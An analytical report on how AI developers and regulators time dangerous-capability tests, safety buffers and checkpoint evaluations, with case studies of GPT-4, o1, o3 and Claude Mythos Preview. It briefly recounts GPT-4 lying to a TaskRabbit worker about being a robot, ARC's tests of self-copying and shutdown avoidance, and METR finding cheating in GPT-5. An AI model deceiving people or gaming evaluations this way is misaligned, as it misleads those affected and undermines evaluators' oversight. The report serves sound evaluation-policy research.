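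That number is set at the point of danger, so it provides no buffer. In 2024, Stein-Perlman raised a similar concern about a previous version of the threshold, which was roughly 1,000x growth in a year. He pointed out that by the time a developer has observed a year of such growth, progress will already be faster than that. Anthropic can also act on an expected doubling, which helps if its forecasts are good. It says it may be sensible to add earlier thresholds that are easier to measure, but it has not yet done so. Those would bring back something like a trigger.

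Anthropic said it made the rewrite partly because it is hard to tell when a model has crossed a threshold. Its models had clearly approached some of the old thresholds, but tests could not show whether they had passed them. In biology, the models did well on most of the quick, easy tests, so those tests could no longer show that the risk was low, but the high scores were not strong evidence that it was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the result was ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. When it was uncertain whether a model had passed a threshold, Anthropic applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution.

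This is a problem for any safety buffer expressed as a test score. If a score does not show where danger begins, a developer cannot set a buffer of 6x, or 20 tasks, below it. But the same uncertainty is a reason for a larger buffer, and Anthropic's account doesn't explain why it chose no numerical margin.

The other reason for the rewrite was competition. Anthropic argued that a single company could not meet the strictest requirements alone, and that pausing while others continued could make the world less safe. Williams and Freund's main concern in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI, is the loss of the old commitment to pause. A trigger is less useful if a company can reach it and continue development. However, Williams and Freund doubt that Anthropic would have paused even under the old policy, because it had an escape clause for cases in which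 competitors did not take similar precautions.

They also see a benefit in the new approach. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could force Anthropic to adopt very expensive safeguards or stop, which gave it a reason not to make the declaration. It can now admit that a risk is high without that consequence. But Williams and Freund note that the company still largely reports on itself. Outside review of a Risk Report becomes mandatory only when the report covers a model capable of dramatically accelerating AI research and omits information that a reader would need to judge the risk. (Since April 2026, the trust that helps oversee Anthropic can also request a review.)

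### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

In its first Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models after every 6x increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. Anthropic also used a 6x figure, but for the size of its safety buffer.

Google DeepMind planned to cover the interval between tests with early warning evaluations, whose pass marks would be low enough to show when a model might reach a danger threshold (a "Critical Capability Level") before the next round. This amounts to a trigger with a safety buffer above it, and the framework used the term "safety buffer" but did not give the buffer's size. Anthropic's 2023 numbers left room for 1.5x further growth after a model had grown by the full interval since its last test. Google DeepMind would have needed a 9x buffer to leave the same room.

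In February 2025 Google DeepMind dropped both intervals. It promised instead to test its most powerful models "regularly", along with any model that might be exceptionally more capable than its predecessors. The pass mark became an "alert threshold". The company said it might lower this threshold or test more often if rapid progress made the buffer inadequate. It also said it would give models suitable scaffolds during the tests, to bring the results closer to what users could achieve. A revision in September 2025 kept the alert thresholds.

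In December 2025 SaferAI criticised Google DeepMind for not explaining how it counts post-training enhancements. Without that explanation, outsiders can't interpret a score just below the alert threshold. Such a score may be reassuring if the company has already allowed for better scaffolds and several months of reinforcement learning, but if it has allowed only for the usual growth in compute, the model could cross the danger threshold before the next test.

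The progress made in three months of fine-tuning also varies, since it can now include a long reinforcement-learning run. With a calendar-based schedule, nobody needs to measure the enhancements, but the buffer must be large enough for the most productive three months.

### OpenAI's move from training to release

OpenAI had the most frequent testing schedule. In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, it committed to evaluating its most advanced models at every 2x increase in effective compute during training and after major algorithmic breakthroughs. This schedule would have allowed a smaller buffer than Anthropic's, because a 3x buffer would have left the same room for 1.5x growth after the latest possible test. OpenAI did not publish a buffer size.

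The first version also set a demanding standard for which models to test. To measure the worst known case, OpenAI planned to use base models with carefully written prompts, and versions it had fine-tuned for a particular kind of misuse, with no safeguards in place. This approach reduces the gap between an unfinished model and the released one.

Under the framework, OpenAI would also strengthen its security if it forecast that a model would reach the "high" risk level, without waiting for a test to confirm it. Such a forecast can serve as a buffer, although its value depends on whether the company can predict sudden gains.

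In April 2025 OpenAI replaced this schedule with one based on deployment. It now had to test in cases such as these:

- It plans to release a new frontier model.
- It has an agent that is substantially more capable than earlier systems, even if only its own staff use it.
- It changes how people can use an existing model, for example by releasing the weights or allowing fine-tuning.
- An update or a smaller copy of a model turns out to be unexpectedly capable.

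The last case matters most for a model that continues to train after its test. A company can only find out that an update is unexpectedly capable by measuring it, and the 2025 framework set no interval for those measurements. Olmo 3.1, for example, came from three further weeks of reinforcement learning on Olmo 3. If OpenAI had developed it and treated it as a new frontier model, the framework would have required a full assessment. If OpenAI had treated it as an update, the requirement would have depended on how much improvement the company expected.

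The 2025 framework also required safeguards during development for a model at the "Critical" level. OpenAI therefore needed to know before training ended whether a model had reached that level, but the framework no longer specified when to test for it.

To elicit a model's capabilities, OpenAI promised to test with the best available scaffolds, the most capable settings and a version that rarely refuses. It no longer promised to fine-tune a version for each kind of misuse, but tied fine-tuning to the access attackers would have, as when it releases the weights. It said that any single test gives a lower bound on what a model can do in the real world and that it takes this uncertainty into account, but not how large an allowance it makes. Two evaluators could therefore follow the framework and reach different conclusions about the same score, one by adding a few points and the other by assuming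 the score might double.

OpenAI's automated tests have "indicator thresholds", scores that suggest a model may have reached a dangerous capability. A score above one leads to a closer investigation. These thresholds provide a buffer only if OpenAI sets them far enough below the danger threshold.

### The European Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce the "systemic risks" of the most capable general-purpose models. The Act describes these duties broadly, and Williams and Freund explain that the Safety and Security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets them out in detail. Independent experts drafted the Code, and the European Commission published it in July 2025.

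Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies must meet the duties in the Act whether or not they sign. Signatories can use the Code to show that they comply, while other companies must show it in some other way. The duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Act as adopted gave the Commission the power to enforce them, including by fines, from August 2026.

The Code contains the clearest public requirement for a safety buffer. A company must divide each systemic risk into measurable tiers, such as levels of capability, and decide which are acceptable. When it judges a model against these tiers, it must include a safety margin that takes account of three kinds of uncertainty:

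- The source of the risk may change, for example because the model's capabilities improve after the assessment.
- The assessment may be wrong, for example because the testers did not elicit the model's full capability or because similar assessments have been inaccurate in the past.
- The safeguards may fail, for example because users find a way around them.

The first two correspond to most of the factors in a buffer: growth, further post-training, the elicitation gap and measurement error. The third concerns safeguards, which a buffer for capability alone does not cover. The Code requires the margin to be appropriate to the risk but does not specify its size or how to combine its parts. A company could therefore comply with a margin of 2x or 20x if it had a convincing justification.

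The reference to past accuracy is useful because a company that tests a checkpoint and later the released model learns how much the score changed. After several models, it can use these changes to estimate the next one. If the company's margin is smaller than its past gains, the Commission can ask why.

The Code requires a company to complete a full assessment before it puts a model on the EU market. The company must also set points throughout the model's life at which it will run lighter, often automated, tests. These points can be based on time, training compute, stage of development, the number of people with access, computation during use or the tools available to the model. This list is broader than any of the companies' old schedules. For instance, a company could require a test when reinforcement learning begins or when it doubles the token budget, neither of which would count as a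 4x increase in pre-training compute. But each company chooses and justifies its own points.

Under the Code, a company must keep assessing a model after release. If the model's capabilities change materially, for example through further post-training, new tools or more computation during use, the company must update its report to the Commission. For its most capable models on the market, it must generally update the report at least every six months, with exceptions such as a model whose capabilities have not changed.

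Testers must also use state-of-the-art elicitation, to match what realistic attackers could achieve and the tools ordinary users will have. In a case like GPT-6 Astra's, where one harness discarded the model's reasoning and another kept it, testing only in the weaker harness would be hard to defend under this rule.

A company may sometimes skip some steps in assessing a new model, such as an evaluation by independent outsiders, by relying on an assessment of another model. The other model must already have gone through a full assessment or meet similar conditions, and the company must know enough about it to make the comparison. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences, and must have no known change in its design, capabilities or behaviour that could increase the risk.

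This exemption suits a smaller or weaker version of a tested model. It rarely helps a company that has tested an early checkpoint and wants to release the finished model, because the finished model usually scores higher. If the invented checkpoint solved 25 tasks and the released model solves 33, the company can't use the comparison to avoid the full requirements. It can still use the checkpoint's results as evidence, but its safety margin must account for the difference.

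### Modified versions under California law

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment when they release a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. A company that trains a model further after its first release may therefore have to publish a second summary, depending on whether the change is substantial. The law does not set a safety buffer or require testing at any particular checkpoint.

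Developers must also report to the state, normally every three months, on catastrophic risks from models they use internally. Williams and Freund consider the contents of Anthropic's Risk Reports broadly consistent with these reports and with what the EU Code calls for. Anthropic keeps a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal duties, so it can loosen its voluntary policy without changing its legal obligations.

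## What did tests of unfinished models show, and what did they miss?

Since 2023, AI developers have repeatedly tested one version of a model and released a later one. The public record is incomplete because companies often describe the tested version vaguely and rarely publish scores for both versions. Most examples come from OpenAI, which has disclosed more about its tests than many of its competitors.

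### Early versions of GPT-4

Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI gave several early versions to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit whose evaluation team later became METR. ARC tested whether the model could copy itself to other computers and acquire resources without human help. ARC put GPT-4 in a simple scaffold that could run code and gave it tasks such as phishing a particular person, setting up an open-source language model on a new server and hiding its traces.

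In one task, the model asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a marketplace for odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA (a puzzle websites use to keep out bots). When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have a vision impairment. ARC still found the early versions ineffective at copying themselves, acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown.

According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, ARC could not fine-tune the model and never had access to the version OpenAI released. The released version could take in longer texts and, in some cases, was better at solving problems. OpenAI acknowledged that these improvements were relevant to some of the factors that had limited the earlier versions ARC tested. Taking in longer texts matters because an agent that has to install software, recover from errors and keep track of a plan can easily run out of room for text. OpenAI did not say how much difference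 the improvements made.

OpenAI could apply ARC's finding to the released model only by judging that these improvements were too small to matter. That may well have been true, but ARC had not tested it. OpenAI's technical report, as quoted in the LessWrong post *GPT-4*, described experiments on the final version as a next step, although the model was already public by then. METR later explained in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* that it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or provided meaningful oversight.

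Later training also made GPT-4 more likely to refuse harmful requests. OpenAI published answers from an early version and the released version, and in several examples the early version wrote extremist or misleading posts that the released version refused to write. One advantage of testing an early version is therefore that refusals are less likely to hide what the model can do. The ideal model to test would have combined the early version's tendency to comply with the released version's skills. Developers now try to build roughly this when they make a helpful-only model.

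### GPT-4o and o1-preview

OpenAI tested GPT-4o closer to its final form. In the fourth phase of red teaming, 65 testers probed candidate versions of the final model for harmful behaviour. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*, they used the voice mode of its iPhone app, much as customers would.

The criticism of GPT-4o was about the time allowed for testing. Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes again* recounts a report that OpenAI planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. If a company has already fixed the release date, testing the right version may not help much, because testers have little time to investigate a worrying result and the company is under pressure to interpret it favourably.

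OpenAI initially published results for a near-final checkpoint of o1-preview, which came out in September 2024. In December, it published persuasion results for the released version. This rare before-and-after comparison is hard to interpret because OpenAI had also switched to a newer version of GPT-4o, which serves as the opponent or the benchmark in several of the tests. Any change in o1-preview's scores on those tests could have come from either model.

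### Why o1 seemed worse than its predecessor

OpenAI released the full o1 on December 5, 2024. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) originally stated that its evaluations covered the whole family of o1 models and that the production model's exact scores might vary slightly. On several tests, however, o1 scored lower than o1-preview, the model it replaced:

| Test | o1-preview | o1 checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
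| Hacking tasks, high-school level | 50% | 46% |
| Hacking tasks, college level | 25% | 13% |
| Hacking tasks, professional level | 16% | 13% |
| Machine-learning competitions (MLE-bench) | 37% | 24% |
| Software problems (SWE-bench Verified) | 41.3% | 40.9% |
| Laboratory protocols (BioLP-Bench) | 36% | 33–34% |

In the hacking tasks, the model had to break into a deliberately vulnerable system and find hidden text. It had 12 attempts at each task, with up to 60 rounds of tool use per attempt. MLE-bench consists of 75 competitions in which an agent designs and trains machine-learning models. Its scores in the table are the share of competitions in which the agent earned a bronze medal or better in at least one of ten attempts.

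On December 19, OpenAI (2024) added a section to the o1 system card identifying the two versions of the model it had tested. It had used a near-final checkpoint for the dangerous-capability evaluations and external red teaming, and the released version for other safety tests, such as whether the model refuses harmful requests. Further post-training between the two versions had made the model better at following instructions and formats. OpenAI decided that the earlier results still applied because the base model was the same and the improvements were incremental.

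This decision is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's own explanation that o1-preview outscored the checkpoint on hacking mostly because it followed instructions better. If that is right, and OpenAI fixed the checkpoint's weakness before release, the released model could have scored noticeably higher. The card contains no hacking scores for the released version, so outsiders can't check.

The other scores partly fit this explanation. In the hacking tasks, the model has to issue a long series of commands, and a badly formatted one can waste a round. The two models did about equally well on SWE-bench Verified, which depended less on formatting commands correctly because o1 could not yet run code or edit files and OpenAI chose a scaffold that worked without those tools. MLE-bench fits less well, since the models were also similar with only a few attempts, and the gap appeared as the number of attempts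 grew.

Some of the differences may be due to chance. OpenAI used just over a hundred hacking tasks, divided among the three levels. If 40 of them were at college level, the drop from 25% to 13% would be only five tasks. The gap on MLE-bench was about 10 of the 75 competitions.

### Did the choice of checkpoint matter?

Testing an unfinished checkpoint probably didn't change OpenAI's decision to release o1. Under its framework at the time, the company could release a model if it rated the risk "medium" or lower after safeguards. It rated o1 "low" for cyberattack and autonomy, so either rating would have had to rise two levels to block the release.

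The rating for chemical and biological weapons was already "medium", only one level below "high". But the biology tests were mostly questions about knowledge and laboratory problems, which depend less on using tools in the right format. On BioLP-Bench, the checkpoint was only 2 to 3 points below o1-preview. The extra training therefore seems to have mattered least where o1 had the smallest margin. This evidence is indirect, and OpenAI could have obtained better by repeating its automated tests on the released model.

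In *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, thezvi was mainly worried about later models. He would not have been surprised if o1 deserved a "medium" rating in more areas, but a "high" rating would have surprised him. He argued that if OpenAI repeated the mistakes of testing an early checkpoint and eliciting its capabilities poorly, it could rate a future model "medium" when it was actually "high".

An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon defended the company by saying that the released o1 was better than o1-preview "in every meaningful way". He said that these evaluations are meant to certify that a model isn't dangerous, and that OpenAI had run them on a checkpoint that followed instructions less well. As thezvi pointed out, this makes the problem worse, because a safety test needs to set an upper limit on the released model's capabilities, and a weaker model's score doesn't provide one.

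The unclear labelling also misled people who read the card closely. Dylan Patel, an industry analyst, concluded that OpenAI had made o1 worse than o1-preview. thezvi had finished the first draft of his review before he realised many of the scores belonged to a different version. He then overcorrected and assumed the refusal tests had also used the checkpoint, when OpenAI had run them on the released model. He also guessed METR had tested the final model, but it had tested an earlier checkpoint. He asked OpenAI on December 11 which tests covered which version, and two days later he still had no substantive answer.

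OpenAI issued its clarification two weeks after the release. By then it had launched, on December 17, another improved version of o1 that the card does not cover.

### METR's test of o1

METR's results show how much testers can underestimate a checkpoint they know little about. In METR's basic scaffold, the o1 checkpoint seemed to do worse than the best public model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. METR then adapted the scaffold slightly, partly by having the model choose among six options at each step. With these changes, the checkpoint performed about as well as humans given two hours per task, and better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet had in the basic scaffold.

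Even after these changes, METR estimated that about 70% of the remaining failures were probably spurious. The model often failed to use its tools correctly, and METR didn't know which tool formats OpenAI had used in training. The checkpoint also solved a reasoning task that METR had never seen a public model solve. METR therefore did not consider its result a good upper bound on what the model could do with better scaffolding or more training.

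In the invented cyber test, a checkpoint that solved 25 of 100 tasks would have failed 75. If 70% of those failures were spurious, that would be about 52 tasks. If better tools turned half of them into successes, the checkpoint would solve 51 tasks and exceed the trigger of 40. If the tools turned two thirds into successes, it would reach the danger threshold of 60 without further training. In a case like this, the elicitation gap could be much larger than the gain from the last few weeks of post-training.

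The two problems also overlap. Further training in following instructions and formats would probably remove some of the spurious failures, so the released model might do better in the same scaffold even if its reasoning had not improved.

The American and British governments' AI safety institutes also tested a version of o1 before its release. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) called their results a partial assessment at a particular point in time, and warned that testing an updated version might produce different findings. OpenAI did not include these results in its card.

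### Shorter tests for o3

For o3-mini, released in early 2025, OpenAI reported more clearly which versions it tested. According to the *o3-mini System Card*, OpenAI used a near-final checkpoint for red teaming and for two persuasion tests with human participants, and the launched model for everything else. OpenAI again judged that the checkpoint's results remained valid, because the later improvements were small and the base model was the same.

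This division makes sense because a company can easily repeat automated tests on the final model, while tests with human participants take longer to organise. The company could also compare the automated scores of the unfinished and final models to check whether the last stage of training had made much difference. If the scores barely changed, it would have some reason to trust the results of the human tests it had not repeated.

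In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had sharply cut its testing time. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, testers had six months for GPT-4 but only days for o3. The newspaper relied on eight people familiar with the testing (*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025). They described the tests as less thorough and short of resources. A former member of OpenAI's technical staff called it bad practice to test checkpoints of a model still in development.

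OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models and that automation had made the tests more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

Automation can explain part of the reduction. The Frontier Model Forum estimates that a few days are enough to compare a new model with older ones automatically, but often not enough to study a model near a danger threshold more closely.

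OpenAI also argued that the versions were nearly identical, but the strength of that argument depends on what kind of similarity it meant. The o1 scores suggest that two checkpoints can share a base model and differ by only a little training, yet perform differently on a task that requires strict formatting. Published scores for both versions of o3 would have been more convincing than OpenAI's assurance.

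After the report, OpenAI released o3 together with a smaller model, o4-mini. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the test results, concluded that neither model reached the "high" threshold in any of the three areas the company tracks.

The Financial Times also reported that OpenAI had fine-tuned only older, less capable models to see whether they could be made more dangerous. This could cause tests to miss more dangerous capabilities than the choice of checkpoint does. In the o1 tests, a fine-tuned GPT-4o completed one task involving AlphaFold, a program that predicts protein structures, in 10% of its attempts. No other model OpenAI tested, including o1, completed it. There were so few attempts that 10% may be a single success, so this is only weak evidence that an older model with special training can sometimes do something that a newer model without it cannot.

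### Scores from several snapshots

Since at least 2025, Anthropic has tested several snapshots of a model, including helpful-only versions. It did this for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4, and later for Claude Opus 5.

Unlike a single near-final test, this approach lets the developer see whether a skill is still improving. It also lets the developer compare the release candidate with a helpful-only snapshot to estimate how much refusals lower the candidate's score.

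*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) found that companies rarely test models both with and without safeguards. Google tested only versions of Gemini 1.5 with safeguards. Anthropic tested "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5, but didn't report how often they still refused or how the safeguarded versions scored. Bowen and colleagues praised the o1 system card because OpenAI had tested o1 both with and without safety training. They also found that METR and the UK institute mostly tested models with safeguards, possibly because companies didn't give them access to versions without safeguards.

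A developer can't always get a "pre-mitigation" model, meaning one without safeguards, from an earlier stage of training. If it trains a model to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests at the same time, no snapshot exists from before the safety training, so it has to make a helpful-only model separately for the tests. That model may have had less training of other kinds than the released model, so its scores can also be too low.

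OpenAI's results for o1 show that scores can differ slightly, in either direction, between versions that share a base model. On MLE-bench, the version without safety training earned a medal in 27% of competitions, and the near-final version with safety training did so in 24%. On a test of laboratory protocols, the version with safety training scored 2 points higher.

Individual tasks varied much more. In one, the model had to find the published genetic sequence of an Ebola virus in an online archive and report the first 60 letters:

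| Version | Success rate in OpenAI's scaffold | Success rate in an outside company's browser scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview without safety training | 0% | not reported |
| o1-preview with safety training | 100% | 0% |
| o1 without safety training | 83% | not reported |
| o1 with safety training | 83% | 17% |

Safety training probably didn't teach o1-preview how to search an archive. More likely, the version without safety training had trouble with the scaffold or the format. OpenAI describes these as success rates over ten attempts, but ten attempts can't produce a rate of 83%, so the number of valid attempts must have varied. A developer that tested only one version in one scaffold could have reported either 0% or 100% for o1-preview.

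Testing several snapshots and using the highest score for each skill is therefore safer. The highest score tends to overstate ability somewhat, because it partly reflects luck. Suppose five snapshots in the invented cyber test are equally capable, and each has a 25% chance of solving any given task. They would each solve 25 tasks on average, but the best of the five would typically solve about 30. This error of about five tasks makes the estimate more cautious, and it is small compared with the buffer of 20 tasks.

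### What outside testers can find out

When METR tested GPT-5 before its release in August 2025, it asked OpenAI to complete an "assurance checklist". The answers made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading, according to its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). METR also used an AI system to review GPT-5's reasoning for signs of deliberate underperformance, and concluded that this was unlikely. The same review found many cases of cheating.

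The checklist addresses a weakness in METR's earlier work on o1, when METR lacked information about the model's training. A company knows whether it is still training a model, which tool formats it has used and whether it has a stronger internal version. An outside tester usually can't learn these things by running the model. But METR still has to rely on the company's answers.

Outside testers also tend to publish after the release. Anthropic released an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on October 22, 2024, and the US institute published its report on the model four weeks later (US AISI, 2024). METR published its o1 report on January 31, 2025, eight weeks after that model's release. The companies may have seen the results earlier, but the public could not use them before release to judge whether the models were ready.

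### Two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview

In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) tested two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated 32-step network attack. The earlier checkpoint completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 runs, and the newer one in 6 of 10.

Ten runs of each checkpoint are too few to establish any difference in attack success rate, even though the observed rate doubled. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples, gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.37. If the two checkpoints were equally capable, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in more than a third of such comparisons. The true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65% for the earlier checkpoint and from 26% to 88% for the newer one.

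The institute would need 40 to 50 runs of each checkpoint to have a four in five chance of detecting a real rise from 30% to 60%. Counting how many of the 32 steps each run completed would also help, because it distinguishes a run that failed at the first step from one that failed at the last.

The lack of a significant difference is not reassuring for a safety decision. A rise from 30% to 60% would multiply the odds of success by 3.5. On the curve that Lifland and colleagues fitted to a programming benchmark, that corresponds to about 12 times as much effective compute, twice Anthropic's old 6x buffer. A cyber test may follow a different curve, but a developer that had seen only the earlier checkpoint's result could not have ruled out an increase of this size. The developer would also have known little about the model's initial ability, since even the first checkpoint might have been able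 to complete the attack more than half the time.

### How often the versions can be compared

The table covers the OpenAI models and Mythos Preview.

| Model | Version tested for dangerous capabilities | Tests of a later version | Measured difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Several early versions, by ARC | None by ARC before release | No figure; OpenAI noted relevant improvements |
| GPT-4o | Successive versions, in red teaming | Red teamers used candidates for the final model | No figure; the testing was exploratory |
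| o1-preview | Near-final checkpoint | Persuasion tests on the released version | Unclear, because the comparison model also changed |
| o1 | Near-final checkpoint; an earlier one for METR | Other safety tests on the released version | No figure; the checkpoint scored up to 13 points below o1-preview |
| o3-mini | Mostly the launched model | Automated tests on the launched model | No figure for the tests done only on the checkpoint |
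| o3 | Checkpoints, according to the Financial Times | No details in OpenAI's reply | No figure; OpenAI called the versions nearly identical |
| Claude Mythos Preview | An early checkpoint, by the UK institute | The same simulated attack on a newer checkpoint | 3 of 10 and 6 of 10 runs, not statistically significant |

Outsiders can compare two versions on the same dangerous-capability test, with no known change to the test, in only one of these seven cases, Mythos Preview. The sample in that case is too small to tell whether the newer version was better. DeepSeek's stage-by-stage scores for R1 show that such comparisons are feasible, but those scores covered skills such as mathematics and programming rather than dangerous capabilities.

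## When is testing an unfinished model enough?

A developer can rely on a test of an unfinished model if the result is so far below the danger threshold that nothing still to come could close the gap, and if a check of the finished model turns up no surprises. Six conditions together make that case:

1. The tested and released models share a base model.
2. The developer knows what training remains and can put an upper limit on its likely gain.
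3. The testers got the most out of the tested version. They removed its refusals, gave it good tools and some fine-tuning, and allowed as much computation as a real attacker could afford.
4. The result lies below the danger threshold by more than that limit plus the other parts of the buffer.
5. Quick tests on the final model show no unexpected jump.
6. The developer can reverse the release if its estimate proves wrong.

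### The same base model

If a model is pre-trained further after testing, the released version may gain knowledge that the tested one lacked, and the buffer has to cover that gain too. Using the same base model for both versions removes this problem, but it does not limit what post-training can add. DeepSeek-V3 and R1 came from the same base model, but R1 scored about twice as high on the AIME mathematics contest. OpenAI's argument that o1's base model had not changed therefore only partly justified relying on the earlier tests.

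Testing an unfinished model would be more useful if similar checkpoints responded in the same way to the same further training. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) tested this in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, using a partly trained model with 1 billion parameters. They made six copies and trained each on 500 million more tokens from a different source, such as web pages, mathematics, or "safety text" made up of harmful scenarios and critiques of unsafe answers. After identical instruction tuning, all six scored within about one point of each other on following instructions, refusing harmful requests and general capability, so a developer would have treated them as interchangeable.

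Lu and colleagues then gave every copy the same preference tuning for helpfulness. The refusal rate on harmful requests fell by 32 points in the copy that had last seen web pages, and by 24 points in the copy that had last seen safety text. They also trained these two copies with reinforcement learning to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers:

| Last material in pre-training | Accuracy on the arithmetic task | Fall in refusal rate |
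|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 59.4% | 16.9 points |
| Safety text | 58.7% | 6.1 points |

Both copies learned the arithmetic equally well, along overlapping paths, and a second arithmetic task gave the same pattern. The copies diverged only in refusal, which the training did not reward. The equal gain in the trained skill is mildly reassuring for dangerous-capability tests, but a result from simple arithmetic in a tiny model may not hold for cyberattack skills in a large one.

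The effect also shrank as the last batch of text became a smaller share of the model's training. The difference in lost refusals was 9.1 points when that batch equalled about 1% of earlier training, 3.0 points at 0.1% (within the noise) and about 0.5 points at 0.01%. A short final batch therefore hardly mattered in a fully pre-trained model. Lu and colleagues did not try a longer one on such a model.

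The practical lesson is mostly about safeguards. A developer should test refusals on the released model, even if an earlier checkpoint refused reliably and the training after it was unrelated to safety.

### A limit on the remaining gain

To set an upper limit on the gain from the remaining training, a developer first has to know what that training consists of. Three weeks of reinforcement learning on hacking tasks requires a much larger margin than a week of work on answer formats. The developer can then look at how much the same stage of training added to its previous models' capabilities.

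Suppose the stage added 5, 7, 9 and 12 tasks to the last four models' scores on the invented cyber test. If the next gain is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, it has a one in five chance of exceeding 12. The developer would need 19 past models to reduce the chance of a new largest gain to one in 20, and no company has that many comparable models. The developer therefore has to set its limit for the next gain well above the largest past gain, and higher still if it plans to use more compute than before.

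Some changes have no past gain to base a buffer on. The Frontier Model Forum says that a qualitatively new ability, such as operating a computer, may need its own assessment even if the model scores lower than its predecessors on traditional benchmarks. If the remaining training will add such an ability, the developer should wait and test afterwards.

Testing a later checkpoint is the simplest way to make the limit smaller, but the developer has to check each skill separately. R1's programming score was still rising quickly when its mathematics score had nearly levelled off.

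### Testing during training

An unfinished model is harder to test well than a finished one. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic gave two reasons why a model partway through training might do worse than expected: some slow or expensive fine-tuning stages have not happened yet, and performance may not rise in step with compute during a run.

Anthropic chose to fine-tune the checkpoint before testing it and rely on the 6x safety buffer to cover whatever the fine-tuning missed. It considered this method provisional. One possible refinement was to adjust the difficulty of the tasks to account for the checkpoint's limitations. At higher risk levels, Anthropic thought it might give the checkpoint the full fine-tuning that a finished model gets.

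Adjusting the difficulty requires evidence about how checkpoints compare with finished models. If fine-tuned checkpoints of earlier models typically solved half as many tasks as the finished versions, a developer could halve the trigger or use correspondingly easier tasks. With data from only one or two earlier models, the adjustment is a guess, and the buffer has to cover its error.

Full fine-tuning leaves less for the buffer to cover, but it costs more and takes longer. The extra cost and time were modest in 2023, when post-training was cheap. If the last stage is now a long run of reinforcement learning, full fine-tuning in the middle of pre-training would mean doing that run twice.

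At any stage, testers should use a helpful-only version of the model and allow enough computation. OpenAI tests capabilities at maximum reasoning effort to get an upper bound, according to its *GPT-5.6 August update*. This is sound practice, but the result is an upper bound only for the scaffold and tools used in the test. Maximum effort is also less useful for a checkpoint that has not yet learned to reason at length, because it may stop early however many tokens it has. For such a checkpoint, several attempts at each task are a better use of the computation.

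### Tests that are sure to go off first

A developer does not always need its hardest tests or its best elicitation. In *Model evals for dangerous capabilities*, Stein-Perlman argues that full tests can waste money when a model is far from dangerous. They may also be uninformative, because a model that scores close to zero on a very hard test could improve a lot without its score changing.

He suggests using a strictly easier version of the same test. Any model that can pass the hard version can also pass the easy one, so a developer loses nothing by postponing the hard version until a model passes the easy one. A developer can also use a separate, cheaper test with a pass mark low enough that a model would reach it before it could pass the hard test. The less predictable the relationship between the two tests, the lower the pass mark has to be.

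Suppose a real attack takes ten steps in a row and the easy test consists of two of them. A model that gets each step right 71% of the time passes the easy test about half the time but completes the attack in only 3% of attempts. It would need to get each step right about 93% of the time to complete half of its attacks. The easy test therefore gives a warning while the attack still nearly always fails.

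That warning may be too short to act on. *Declare and Justify* (2024) points out that early-warning tests depend on there being enough time and compute between the precursor skill and the dangerous one for evaluators to notice and stop. If three weeks of reinforcement learning can take a model from 71% to 93% per step, a developer that tests every three months may never see the warning. Stein-Perlman's condition is that a developer that may be near a danger threshold should have the full tests ready to run, or be prepared to pause until it has run them.

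He applies the same reasoning to weak elicitation, which is acceptable if the safety buffer is large enough. But he argues that fine-tuning, step-by-step reasoning and basic tools can add so much capability that no reasonable buffer would make up for leaving them out, so the developer more or less has to use them. Even the gap between decent and excellent elicitation can be large and unpredictable. METR ran into this problem with o1, even after it had adapted its scaffold.

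Easy tests are safer than weak elicitation because a developer can see how much easier a task is and check it against earlier models or human testers, but usually can't tell how much ability its testers failed to draw out.

### A wide margin in practice

A developer well behind the leading companies has the best case for cheap tests. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a draft policy that such a developer could adapt. Under it, the developer considers a model safe to develop and release, as far as catastrophic risk is concerned, if the model meets three requirements:

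- It scores below the leading models of early 2024 (METR's example) on general benchmarks in areas such as mathematics and programming.
- It scores substantially below those models and human experts on cheap tests related to biological weapons, cyberattack and AI research.
- It has had no special training on chemical or biological data.

METR supplies reference scores, and each developer would set its own limits well below them. On BioLP-Bench, a test of laboratory protocols, for example, human experts average 38.4% and GPT-4o scored 20%. The developer would also forecast how much more training compute its models would need to exceed the limits, and discuss the forecast with an outside auditor every three to six months.

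Once a model fails any requirement, the developer begins the full tests. It repeats them for any model with at least 4x more effective compute than the last one it fully tested, and at least every six months.

Low-effort tests are enough here because even a large error would not bring the model near the danger threshold. The Frontier Model Forum makes the same point about models far from a threshold, and adds that near one, small gains on a benchmark may mean real progress towards danger. However, a developer behind the frontier can catch up quickly by adding reasoning training, as DeepSeek did. Under METR's draft, the developer therefore repeats the tests during development and again before release, which is practical because they take little effort.

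### Early tests or final tests?

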